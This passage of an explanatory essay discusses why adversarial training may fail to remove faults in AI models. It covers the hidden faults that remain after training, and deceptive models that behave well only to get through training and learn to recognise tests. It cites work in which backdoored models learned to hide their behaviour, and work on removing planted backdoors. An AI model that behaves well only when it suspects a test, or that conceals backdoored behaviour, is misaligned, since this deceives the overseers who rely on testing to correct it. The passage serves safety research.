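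Critics reply that the image results relied on a known perturbation set and on labels that stay the same within it. A powerful system searching for plans is not limited to small variations on familiar ones, and developers cannot assume that a slightly altered plan is as good as the original. They could ask people to judge each altered plan, but this would be slow, and people can be fooled too. For some questions, such as whether a business plan will succeed, a tiny change may alter the outcome, so no judge could be both accurate and insensitive to small changes. Some critics also suspect that adversarial training only makes a network rely less on particular fragile features, without correcting the reason it learned them.

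Developers can train only against faults they have found. Each round makes the model look better and often makes it more useful, but the remaining faults are the hardest to see. Training may even introduce new weaknesses while removing old ones, since robustness to one attack often doesn't carry over to another. Training against a strong enough adversary with a wide enough range of attacks might still eventually leave no serious faults, but nobody knows how wide that range would have to be.

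The worry is most serious for a model that behaves well only to get through training. If a model relies on a mistaken rule of thumb, any input that exposes the mistake can help to correct it. But a deceptive model misbehaves only when it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, and training on the tests it fails may teach it to recognise tests better. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training, instead of removing unwanted behaviour from models with deliberately planted backdoors, could teach them to hide it.

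Casper reports that targeted latent training removed planted backdoors fairly successfully without knowledge of the trigger, and he considers the results very encouraging. The researchers could confirm the removal because whoever planted the backdoors knew the triggers. A developer who suspects a hidden fault of unknown origin has no known trigger to test.
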